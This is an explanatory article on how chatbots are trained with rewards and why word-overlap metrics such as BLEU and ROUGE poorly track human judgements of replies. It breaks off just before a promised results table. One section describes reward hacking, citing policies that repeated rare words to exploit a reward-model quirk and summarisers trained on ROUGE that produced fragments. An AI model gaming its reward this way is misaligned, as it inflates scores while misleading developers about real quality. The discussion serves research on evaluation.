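# Rewarding chatbots for good conversation: penalties on dull and repeated replies, and the limits of comparison with reference answers

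## How a chatbot is trained to reply, and what a reward changes

A chatbot is a program that takes a person's message in ordinary language and produces a reply. Developers usually start by training a neural network to imitate a large body of existing text. They then let the network write its own replies, score each one with a number called the reward, and adjust the network so that replies with high rewards become more common. Choosing what the reward should measure is hard in open-ended conversation, because a friendly chat has no single correct next line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) uses three rewards written by hand: one for replies unlikely to draw a dull answer, one against repetition, and one for coherence.

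Some conversations avoid the difficulty because they have a purpose that an outsider can check. A task-oriented system helps a user do something specific, such as book a table or a flight. Jiwei Li, the lead author of the 2016 paper, describes the classic design in the dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020). The program uses a frame, a form with slots for details such as the traveller, date and destination, and asks questions until every slot is filled and the task is complete. Researchers can judge success from the record of the conversation. *TRACER* (2026), a study of how to spot failing conversations early, uses a large collection of booking dialogues between people and counts a hotel, restaurant or train dialogue as a success only if it contains at least one confirmed booking. *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) measures, as percentages,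 how often the system's suggestions match what the user asked for and how often the user receives all the information requested.

A system for open-ended conversation, by contrast, is meant to engage people, comfort them, or talk about whatever they bring up. If someone asks "How was your weekend?", then "Quiet, I finally fixed the bike" and "Too short. Yours?" are both good replies. The transcript contains nothing like a confirmed booking to show whether the conversation succeeded. Today's assistants do both kinds of work, sometimes within one exchange.

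### A probability for every reply

Li and colleagues used a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network with two parts. The encoder reads the message and turns it into a list of numbers. The decoder then writes the reply one word at a time. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) At each step the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the message and on the words already written, and it stops when it produces a special end marker. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole reply y to a message x:

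p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Most current chatbots use a different architecture, the decoder-only transformer, which treats the message and the reply as one running text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers refine language models after their initial training, gives the same product for these models.

Suppose the message is "How old are you?" and the model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.2, then "sixteen" 0.1, then the end marker 0.5. The whole reply has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. Such products soon become too small to work with easily, so researchers use the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability. This replaces multiplication with addition, and the example becomes −1.61 − 2.30 − 0.69, or about −4.6. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more expected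 the text. Each extra word can only lower the sum, which puts long replies at a disadvantage. Dividing by the number of steps, three here, corrects for this and gives about −1.54.

Averages like this one make replies of different lengths comparable. *Teaching Machines to Converse* lists average scores for replies from a model trained on 20 million exchanges from film and television subtitles. As an answer to "How old are you?", "I don't know." scored −0.79 and "Twenty-five." scored −1.64. These scores correspond to probabilities of roughly 0.45 and 0.19 per word, so the evasive reply was much more probable on this measure.

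These probabilities are the product of maximum-likelihood training. The developer takes a message together with the reply that somebody actually gave, computes the log-probability of that reply, and changes the network's internal numbers, its parameters, by a small amount in whatever direction raises it. In the usual notation, training minimises the loss

J = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the words of the recorded reply. If the recorded reply was "I'm sixteen", one step might lift the probability of "sixteen" from 0.10 to 0.11. The probabilities across the vocabulary must add up to one, so "seventeen" and everything else lose a little between them. Li and colleagues repeated this over roughly 80 million message-and-reply pairs from subtitles, with the two preceding turns serving as the message.

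The trained model is good at imitating what people tend to say next, which may not be what a developer wants. Training adjusts the parameters toward a lazy recorded reply just as it does toward a witty one. An excellent reply counts as an error if nobody gave it at that point in the film. The loss also covers only the next turn, so it doesn't reflect whether a reply ends the conversation. For these reasons, Li and colleagues doubted that likelihood was a close stand-in for the real aim, a partner whose replies are interesting, varied and informative enough to keep people talking.

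### Sentences as vectors

The list of numbers that an encoder produces for a sentence is a vector, and it offers a way to compare two sentences without matching their words. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real sentence vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. A high score means the encoder has given two sentences vectors that point in similar directions, usually because the sentences have similar meanings. Li and colleagues based their repetition penalty on this measure.

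### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded reply with a score, called a reward. The model is now called a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. In each round of training, the policy receives a message, draws a reply at random according to these probabilities, and gets a reward only once the reply is finished. The training process then updates the model's parameters and starts another round. Lambert explains that the usual set-up for language models treats the whole reply as a single action with a single reward, whereas a textbook example such as a thermostat collects a reward at every time step.

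The aim is to maximise the expected reward, that is, the reward of each possible reply multiplied by its probability and summed over all replies. Nobody can compute that sum, since the number of possible replies has no limit. The policy gradient, the method that Li and colleagues used, gets around the problem with a piece of calculus. The gradient of a probability (the direction in which to move the parameters to increase it) equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm: ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this turns the impossible sum into an average over the replies that the policy itself produces, and a batch of sampled replies is enough to estimate an average. With one refinement, the baseline b, the formula is

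∇J = E[ (r − b) ∇log p(y | x) ]

where J now stands for the expected reward, r is the reward of the sampled reply y, and E denotes the average over samples. The baseline is a reference level, typically an estimate of the reward that the policy earns on average.

If the baseline is 0.5 and a sampled reply earns 0.8, the difference is +0.3, so the update changes the parameters to make that reply more probable. If the reply had earned 0.2, the difference would have been −0.3, and the same formula would have made it less probable. For example, suppose a policy has only two possible replies, A and B, at 50% each, and a single parameter that shifts probability between them along the standard S-shaped logistic curve. If A is drawn and scores 0.8, one update with a step size of 1 raises its probability to about 54%. Drawing B and scoring it 0.2 has the same effect, because any probability B loses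 goes to A.

Both rewards in this example are positive, so without the baseline each update would raise the probability of whichever reply the policy happened to draw. The policy would still come to favor the better reply in the long run, because a larger reward produces a larger update, but training would be much noisier. Subtracting a baseline removes much of that noise and leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all replies sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying zero by b still gives zero. This holds for any b that does not depend on the reply drawn, such as a running average of past rewards. Li and colleagues trained an additional network to supply the value. Group-relative methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Lambert describes as particularly popular for reasoning tasks, instead have the policy write several replies to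 the same message and score each one relative to the group's average.

Maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of the recorded reply. Training with a reward can raise the probability of any reply the policy can produce, including replies nobody has written down, and can lower the probability of bad ones. The reward can also take into account a reply's later effects, such as how the other speaker responds.

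The simplest versions of the method apply one number to every word in the reply, so a good opening and the stock phrase that follows it are encouraged or discouraged equally, and it takes many samples to work out which part deserved the reward. The model also cannot learn from replies it never produces. A network with random parameters would almost always produce gibberish and gain nothing from any reward. Li and colleagues therefore began with likelihood training, which already yields plausible replies, and then added rewards. Developers still work in that order, and according to Lambert they commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

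### Where the score comes from

A booking system can be rewarded for making a booking, but for open-ended conversation developers have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality they want. Any proxy reflects someone's idea of success. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (Patlan, Tripathi and Korde, 2021) gives two examples from earlier statistical systems. Designers of a form-filling program subtract reward for every additional question, while designers of a conversational program add reward for a longer exchange, provided its statements are not trivial. Resemblance to a recorded reply, as measured by word-counting scores such as BLEU, is also a proxy.

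Hand-written reward formulas are no longer the usual choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. Developers train a reward model on human judgements or reactions to predict how good a reply is. In the most common version, people choose the better of two replies, and training adjusts the model's scores until the gap between them predicts the choice. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. An LLM judge, which needs no such training, is a general-purpose language model prompted to score replies against stated criteria.

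Both of these are still proxies, and any proxy is open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. The update formula contains r but no term for what the designer intended, so a reply that scores well by accident becomes more probable, just as a good reply does. Lambert mentions policies that came to repeat rare words because a quirk in the reward model gave those words high scores, and others that drifted into long, confident answers that were no more helpful than before. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward scores better on new messages too, but the reward is a faulty measure of quality. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model, and treats it as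 something to limit rather than solve.

Anyone who wants to reward good conversation therefore has to ask how to score good replies above bad ones when many different replies would do, and how a model changes after thousands of updates that push it toward higher scores.

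## Why resemblance to a reference answer is a poor test of a reply

One way to score a chatbot's reply is to measure how closely it resembles a reference answer, which is what a person actually said at that point in a recorded conversation. A short program can do this at almost no cost and without human judges. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation used such scores for years before chatbot researchers adopted them. In open-ended conversation, however, the scores agree poorly with people's judgements of the same replies.

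### How BLEU and its relatives work

BLEU, the best known of these metrics, comes from machine translation. Papineni (2002) gives the idea behind it: a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU measures closeness by counting n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words. "Do something" is a 2-gram, or bigram. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

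pₙ = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference) / Σ count in candidate

Both sums run over the distinct n-grams in the candidate. Taking the minimum, called clipping, caps the count of each n-gram at the number of times it appears in the reference. If the reference contains "active" once, the candidate "active active active" has a unigram precision of 1/3 instead of 3/3. With several references, the cap is the highest count in any one of them.

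BLEU then multiplies the precisions for n = 1 up to some maximum N and takes the Nth root of the product, which gives their geometric mean. N is usually 4, while BLEU-2 stops at bigrams. If any precision is zero, the product is zero, so many programs add a tiny constant to the counts, which is called smoothing.

Precision alone would favor very short candidates. For example, the three-word candidate "let's do something" matches perfectly against a nine-word reference that contains that phrase. BLEU therefore applies a brevity penalty, multiplying the score by e^(1 − r/c) when the candidate's length c is less than the reference's length r. For three words against nine, the factor is e^(−2), which reduces a score of 1 to about 0.14. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set to get one BLEU score per system.

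The related metrics differ mainly in what counts as a match. METEOR lines up the words of the two sentences and counts synonyms, different forms of the same word and paraphrases as matches. It combines precision with recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. ROUGE-L, from the ROUGE family of summarisation metrics, finds the longest series of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, even with other words in between.

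Embedding metrics compare vectors instead of words. Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other sentence and averages the similarities. The embedding average metric averages the word vectors in each sentence and takes the cosine similarity of the two averages. Vector extrema also compares one vector per sentence, but builds it from the most extreme value in each dimension, which gives more weight to unusual, informative words. BERTScore, a later metric, uses word vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence.

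### A sensible reply with a score of zero

In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), one speaker asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other suggests a movie. The reference answer is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" This is a perfectly good reply, but its BLEU score is 0 because it has no words in common with the reference.

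If a reply copies the reference but changes "hate" to "love", the speaker turns down the movie because they love movies, which makes no sense. Yet eight of the nine words and six of the eight bigrams still match. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU-2 is √(8/9 × 6/8), or about 0.82. Even BLEU-4 is 0.66, and ROUGE-L is 0.89.

How much a changed word lowers the score depends on its position as well as its meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) gives the reference "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year" and a candidate that differs only in opening with "No". Changing the first word spoils just one n-gram of each length. If the comma and full stop count as words, the four precisions are 10/11, 9/10, 8/9 and 7/8, and BLEU is 0.89 for a reply that contradicts itself. A second pair scores 0.03, although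 one sentence says that the speaker enjoys visiting Disney World annually and the other says that the family goes there every year and it's a favorite trip.

The general argument against reference-based metrics has three premises. Many messages have many good replies, which researchers call the one-to-many property of conversation. Those replies often share few words. The metric compares a new reply with only one of them and doesn't use the message being answered. If these premises are true, a good reply will often get a low score, and a bad reply that reuses the reference's words can get a high one.

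Only testing can show how often a good reply scores poorly because it differs from the reference. A developer could try to reduce the problem by collecting more references, comparing meanings instead of words, or averaging scores over thousands of replies so that the errors might cancel out. The problem may also be smaller in some kinds of conversation, where fewer different replies would be suitable.

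### Comparing the scores with human ratings

Liu and colleagues measured how closely the metrics' scores match people's ratings. They used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical help chats. Each conversation had five candidate replies: a random line from elsewhere in the data, two existing lines chosen by retrieval programs, one reply generated by a neural network, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from the researchers' computer science department rated every reply from 1 (not appropriate) to 5 (very reasonable). The researchers excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with everyone else's.

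They then calculated two correlation coefficients between the average ratings and the scores. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely pairs of numbers x and y follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, so it reflects only whether higher ratings go with higher scores. Suppose four replies with ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.80. The order agrees perfectly and Spearman's coefficient is 1. Pearson's is only 0.80, because the last score jumps far above the line.

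The Spearman correlations with the human ratings were as follows:

| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The bottom row shows that the ratings were reliable. When the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' averages put the replies in nearly the same order. No metric came close to matching the ratings that well. The best was BLEU-2 on Twitter, with a Pearson correlation of 0.39, which means a straight-line prediction from it would account for about 15% of the variation in ratings. On Ubuntu, the researchers could not distinguish any metric's correlation from zero.

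The figure for BLEU-4 is misleadingly good. Almost no candidate shared a run of four words with its reference, and only four had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth. The smoothing constant kept the other scores just above zero, and shorter matches determined their order, so BLEU-4 was effectively a noisy copy of BLEU-2.

Two further checks on the Twitter data suggest that even BLEU-2's modest success depended partly on superficial features. First, Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). This should have little effect on a metric that measures meaning, but the Spearman correlation for BLEU-2 dropped from 0.36 to 0.20. The correlation for BLEU-1, already weak, hardly changed. Second, they compared replies whose length was within about six words of the reference's with the rest. The average BLEU-2 score was 0.074 for replies of similar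 length and 0.042 for the others, although the volunteers rated the two groups almost identically, at 2.66 and 2.57.

The study covered only 100 replies, so a measured correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value anywhere between roughly 0.18 and 0.52. The real uncertainty is greater because the replies belong to only 20 conversations. All the raters came from one department, and each conversation had a single reference. People had also written four of the five candidates, since the retrieval programs copied human lines, so the replies poorly represent what a modern chatbot produces. Later papers sometimes overstate the findings. Sakaeda and Kawahara (2022), in *Generate, Evaluate, and Select*, cite the study as showing no correlation between BLEU and human evaluation, which matches the Ubuntu results but not the Twitter results.

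Still, newer work with other data also finds that scores based on reference answers agree poorly with human judgments. *DRE* (2025) reports correlations below 0.4 for BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR on three collections of open-ended dialogue, while most correlations for language models used as judges were above 0.6. *BALSAM* (2025) found that BLEU and ROUGE agreed very poorly with people across many kinds of tasks in Arabic, where exact matching is harder because a single word can take many forms.

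Zhang and Traum had two people rate replies in 20 conversations between speakers with assigned personalities. The raters' scores correlated at 0.44 with each other, but only at 0.15 and 0.02 with BLEU. This sample is as small as the earlier one, and the replies came from models based on T5, which is much less capable than current chatbots.

### Adding more references

A single reference answer leaves out many other good replies, and the obvious remedy is to collect more references. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, use the example of a caller who tells an emergency operator about a break-in. In the recorded reply, the operator asks when it happened. The operator could equally well ask whether anyone is hurt, ask whether the burglar is still in the house, or promise to send someone.

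Real conversations rarely supply alternative replies, because each message gets only one. In *ΔBLEU*, Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) considered looking for other times someone had sent the same message, but matches become rarer as more of the preceding conversation has to match. They instead searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for similar messages and replies, and took up to 15 replies for each test message. Many of these didn't fit the new conversation, so crowd workers rated them, and the researchers converted the ratings into weights from −1 to +1.

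ΔBLEU changes only BLEU's precision formula. Each matching n-gram gets the weight of the highest-weighted reference that contains it, and that weight may be negative. The denominator multiplies the candidate's n-gram count by the highest weight of any reference for that message, so a perfect match with the best reference still scores 1.

An example from the ΔBLEU paper shows how the metric differs from ordinary BLEU. Someone says that thunder is scarier outdoors, and a friend answers, "play in the rain". The references include a reply about loving the sound of thunder, with a weight of 0.9, and "ohh i love that song", which came from a chat about music and has a weight of −0.2. Suppose a chatbot replies "i love that song". All three of its bigrams appear in the references, so ordinary BLEU gives it a bigram precision of 1. In ΔBLEU, "i love" adds 0.9 because it also occurs in the good reply,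 while "love that" and "that song" each subtract 0.2. The total is 0.5 out of a possible 2.7, a precision of about 0.19.

Galley and colleagues tested the metric by comparing pairs of systems on blocks of 100 replies and correlating the difference in their metric scores with the difference in their human ratings. Ordinary BLEU had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 using one reference, 0.34 using only the highly rated references, and 0.32 using all the references, good and bad. ΔBLEU reached 0.48 using all of them. Averaging over 100 replies removes much of the noise, so these figures aren't comparable with the per-reply correlations of Liu and colleagues. The weights also show that the original reply is not always the best available. In one set, the reply that somebody had really sent had a weight of 0.3, and a borrowed one had 0.8.

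Gupta and colleagues paid people to write the alternatives, collecting four additional replies at each of 6,740 points in 1,000 everyday conversations from the DailyDialog collection. Raters judged 92% of a sample of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% for the originals. The researchers scored each candidate reply by its best match with any one reference. For 500 candidate replies, the Spearman correlation between BLEU-2 and human ratings rose from 0.03 with one reference to 0.21 with five. For example, when a customer asked for the check, one model generated a reply saying it would grab it and be right back. People gave that reply full marks, and its BLEU-2 score rose from 0.03 to 0.33 once the references included other ways of agreeing to fetch the check.

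This is a real improvement, but agreement started very low, and even with five references none of the 11 metrics in the study reached a Spearman correlation of 0.3. Agreement rose steeply up to three to five references, then more slowly, and levelled off at around eight. Gupta and colleagues infer that a handful of references covers the possible replies well enough. If so, the remaining disagreement must come from something other than missing references. The researchers also point out that more references raise the scores of all replies, including dull ones.

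Using many more references creates a related problem, because almost any fluent answer then resembles one of them. *RECOM* (2026) compares models' answers to Reddit questions with every direct reply that people had posted, a median of 14 per question. All five models scored higher against replies to the same question than against replies to a random one, so the metrics detected some relevant content. But the models' BLEU-1 scores differed little, ranging from 21.1% to 22.6%.

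Scoring against a single reference can produce large gaps between models that mean little. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), models' answers to recent questions scored between 0.6% and 7.6% on BLEU-1 against one reference summary, and one model scored almost 11 times as high as another. One of the two leaders, Llama-3.1-8B, had helped write the reference summaries, so part of its lead may reflect its own usual phrasing.

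Cost is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues describe human ratings of references as often infeasible to obtain, and according to *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020), existing collections with several references were either very small or built automatically. Language models could supply alternatives cheaply. *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (2025) asked models to write several different replies to the same message. With prompts that broke the task into simpler steps, two Llama 2 models came close to the quality of the test set's own replies. However, models in the study sometimes wrote too few replies or repeated themselves, and near-duplicates would do little to make up for missing references.

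### Comparing meanings instead of words

Embedding metrics address the second premise, that good replies have few words in common. They can help when two replies make the same point in different words, as with the two sentences about yearly trips to Disney World. They are much less useful when two good replies make different points. Asking when a break-in happened and asking whether anyone is hurt are different questions, and a metric that represented meaning perfectly would score them as different. The Turing reply and the reference also differ in meaning, since the reply accepts the invitation to the movies and the reference declines it.

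The early embedding metrics had trouble even with simple cases. In one Twitter conversation from Liu and colleagues' data, someone writes that they have never felt sadder and asks whether a friend really wants to hear the story. In the reference answer, the friend says they don't mind and have all day. A candidate reply says, "i know, i 'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" Volunteers rated this reply low, but the embedding metrics scored it high. Liu and colleagues suspect that the high score came from the repeated word "i" and the closeness of the vectors for "happy" and "welcome", a word in the reference. Anyone who reads the previous message can see that the reply is awful, but the metrics never use that message, and better word vectors wouldn't change that.

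*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), a larger study with more recent models, separates a reply's resemblance to a reference from its quality. Professional writers scripted conversations about everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. Several models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek v3 and Kimi-K2.5, then wrote the next turn at each point in these conversations. Five people rated how closely the content of each new turn matched the writer's version.

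ROUGE scores had Pearson correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with these ratings, compared with 0.58 for the cosine similarity of the two turns' embeddings. Word overlap is therefore a weak measure even of similarity in content, while modern embeddings are a fairly good one. But the ratings don't measure whether the more similar turn was better.

The same annotators marked whether each turn was a reasonable continuation of the conversation. The models scored about equally, although some stayed much closer to the script than others. This most naturally suggests that a reply can move away from the reference and still be reasonable. Subasic and colleagues instead take the similar scores to suggest that judgements made without a reference are too coarse to pick up the finer qualities of a conversation, and that references remain valuable. A yes-or-no scale may well hide differences between adequate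 and excellent replies. But the remedy is to ask people more detailed questions about quality, and closeness to one writer's script is only one possible measure of that.

### Averaging over many replies

Supporters of BLEU can fairly object that it wasn't designed to grade single sentences. Translation researchers use it to compare whole systems over thousands of sentences, and the errors on individual sentences largely cancel out. If the same happens in conversation, the cinema example is irrelevant.

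Scoring replies against a single reference produces errors that favor some systems over others, so averaging over more test conversations does not cancel them. Gupta and colleagues scored four models and a set of human replies on their whole test set. With one reference, the human replies had an average BLEU-2 score of 0.051, below three of the four models, the best of which scored 0.066. A bland reply made up of common words shares a little with many references, whereas a specific reply shares a lot with only a few, and people tend to write specific replies.

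With five references, the human replies moved well ahead, to 0.164 against 0.106 for the best model. Part of that jump may come from a style shared with the other references, because the study took its human replies from the newly written set. Even with five references, a basic sequence-to-sequence model scored slightly higher than the human replies on two embedding metrics, greedy matching and vector extrema.

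Large test sets can also make a meaningless difference look reliable, because more data gives a more precise estimate of how much replies resemble the references without showing whether the resemblance matters. On the Ubuntu data, Liu and colleagues found that one retrieval program scored 0.650 on the embedding average metric and a simpler one scored 0.571, each with a margin of error of 0.003. The difference is statistically clear, but in the human ratings for the same collection, this metric had no detectable positive relationship with quality.

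System rankings often depend on which metric a researcher picks. In *RECOM*, Falcon3-10B came first on BLEU-1 and Qwen2.5-7B came first on BLEU-4. Zhang and Traum re-examined LAPDOG, a chatbot that looks up short stories to add detail to its assigned personality. Its developers had used word-overlap metrics in both training and testing, and had reported gains over a baseline without the stories. Zhang and Traum found that the original program had dropped some lines from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker. After they retrained both systems on the intact conversations, the baseline led on BLEU, by 8.0 to 6.6, and LAPDOG led on F1, another word-overlap score, by 18.1 to 17.2. The two human raters slightly preferred the baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they rated the original human replies far above both.

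Averaging scores for single replies also misses anything that takes several turns to appear. *MPCEval* (2026), a benchmark for conversations among several people, lists turn-taking and how a topic develops among the things reference-based metrics don't capture. A chatbot that gives the same acceptable answer five times in a row could score well against the reference answer each time.

### Conversations with less room for variety

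Some messages have more good replies than others. Gupta and colleagues contrast "Would you like to dance?", which has relatively few kinds of answer, with "What did you do yesterday?", which can have many. A translator has even less freedom, because the source sentence fixes the meaning of the translation. This helps explain why BLEU can work well for translation and badly for conversation.

Subasic and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 open-ended questions twice each, then judge whether the two answers had similar content. The answers agreed 74% of the time, compared with 93% for 100 points in the scripted, task-focused conversations. The experiment is only a rough guide, because one model both wrote and judged the answers. Subasic and colleagues think that random sampling makes the answers look more varied than human dialogue would be. It seems at least as likely that two people's answers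 would differ more than one model's two attempts, particularly when asked for an opinion.

A technical subject doesn't guarantee this consistency. BLEU-2 did worse on Ubuntu's help chats than on Twitter's small talk. Liu and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The right answers contain specific technical terms that the models were unlikely to produce, and the range of possible replies may have been wider. Someone asking about a broken printer driver might get a command to try, a link, or a question about which version they have. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better when a separate planner has already decided what the program should say and only the wording is left to choose, but they had not tested this.

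Word overlap does track human judgement in one recent case from law. *BenGER* (2026) tests language models on problems in German law, where a solution has to apply the relevant rules to the facts. People graded 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them. Their grades had a correlation of 0.70 with BLEU, 0.68 with ROUGE and 0.72 with METEOR, but only 0.32 with the similarity of sentence embeddings. The length of the solutions explains part of the relationship between word overlap and grades, but not all of it.

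The graders followed a marking scheme based on the same reference solution that the metrics used. Their marks were therefore bound to agree somewhat with the metric scores, because a solution that covered the points in the reference would earn marks and also share words with it. In the cinema conversation, by contrast, neither speaker has a model answer in mind, and seeing the Turing film is as good a plan as doing something active.

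## When a reference answer can still serve as a training reward

A score that is unreliable for any one reply might still be useful in training. Reinforcement learning makes thousands of small updates, so random errors in the reward partly cancel out. With a group-relative method, the score only has to rank several replies to the same message better than chance. But a score that works in testing can still fail in training, because reward hacking can lead the policy to bad replies that no test set contained. Since 2015 researchers have tried rewards based on reference answers in several kinds of writing, with very mixed results.

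### Early training on BLEU and ROUGE

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks directly on the metrics used to test them. They used BLEU as the reward for translations and image captions, and ROUGE-2 for news headlines. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's bigrams that the output contains. Reinforcement learning from random parameters failed, so they began with likelihood training. They then applied the reward to only the last two or three words of each sentence, and extended this part in steps to the whole sentence. BLEU rose from 17.7 to 20.7 on translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 on captions, and ROUGE-2 rose from 13.0 to 16.2 on headlines.

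Ranzato and colleagues found that training a headline model to improve one metric did not reliably improve another. The model trained on likelihood had a BLEU score of 8.2. Training on BLEU raised this to 9.3, but training on ROUGE-2 lowered it to 5.8, although both metrics count words shared with the same reference. The researchers collected no human ratings, so we can't tell from these results whether the headlines got better.

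Later studies did ask people to rate the output. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), reinforcement learning added 0.81 BLEU points to an English-to-French system but hardly changed people's ratings of the translations. The system's developers caution that 500 rated sentences may be too few to reveal such a small gain.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found clear damage. They trained a network to summarise news articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10:

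| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores wrote the least readable summaries. One, about a racing driver, opens with two good sentences and ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and "To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

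The last row of the table shows that training on ROUGE can improve summaries when it is combined with the likelihood loss, although it is commonly said to make them worse. Paulus and colleagues also trained a model on a weighted sum of the two losses, L = γL_reward + (1 − γ)L_likelihood, and people rated its summaries highest on both scales. The likelihood term kept the sentences fluent while the reward improved the choice of content. Today's penalty for drifting from the starting model plays a similar role to the likelihood term.

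Results also depend on the references and on how the reward compares a text with them. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compared a translation system tuned on standard references with one tuned on references that people had reworded. Human raters preferred the second system, although it had a lower BLEU score on the standard references (39.8 versus 45.0). *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, as the reward. Human judges found that the translations kept more of the original meaning, but fluency didn't improve significantly. BLEU fell for three of the four language pairs.

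### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) revisited BLEU with modern language models. They first measured how often it agrees with people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to the same request. They dropped ties, sampled about 900 comparisons, and had other language models write reference answers. They counted an agreement when the answer the user chose had the higher BLEU score, so random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

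Always picking the longer answer agreed with users 65.1% of the time, while BLEU with five references agreed 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, agreed 76.7% and 77.6% of the time, though the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one. In one example, a user asks for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English. Much of the better answer's overlap with the reference came from the two language headings and the number 6.1 (billion).

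Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than the length rule. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 69.5%, probably because they were about 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared. Such a long reference contains many unmatched n-grams, which obscure the differences between the two answers.

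For training, Chang and colleagues took 50,000 requests and their reference answers from Tulu 3, a public collection of instruction data. People wrote slightly under half of the references, and language models wrote the rest. The starting model answered every request, and the researchers kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

This selection made a large difference. In a smaller trial with 1,000 requests and a 7-billion-parameter model, training on the hardest requests gave an average benchmark score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random requests and 33.4 for the easiest. The starting model scored 34.3, so training on the easiest requests did not improve it, probably because its answers to them already resembled the references.

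During training, the policy wrote eight answers to each request, and each answer's BLEU score was its reward. GRPO then converted each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has four answers with BLEU scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.17. The average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.044, so the advantages are −1.13, −0.45, 0 and 1.59. Training makes the last answer more probable even though 0.17 is a low BLEU score.

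The researchers compared this with several alternatives on four benchmarks: MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, and WildBench. These contain varied requests, such as writing and coding tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. The averages were:

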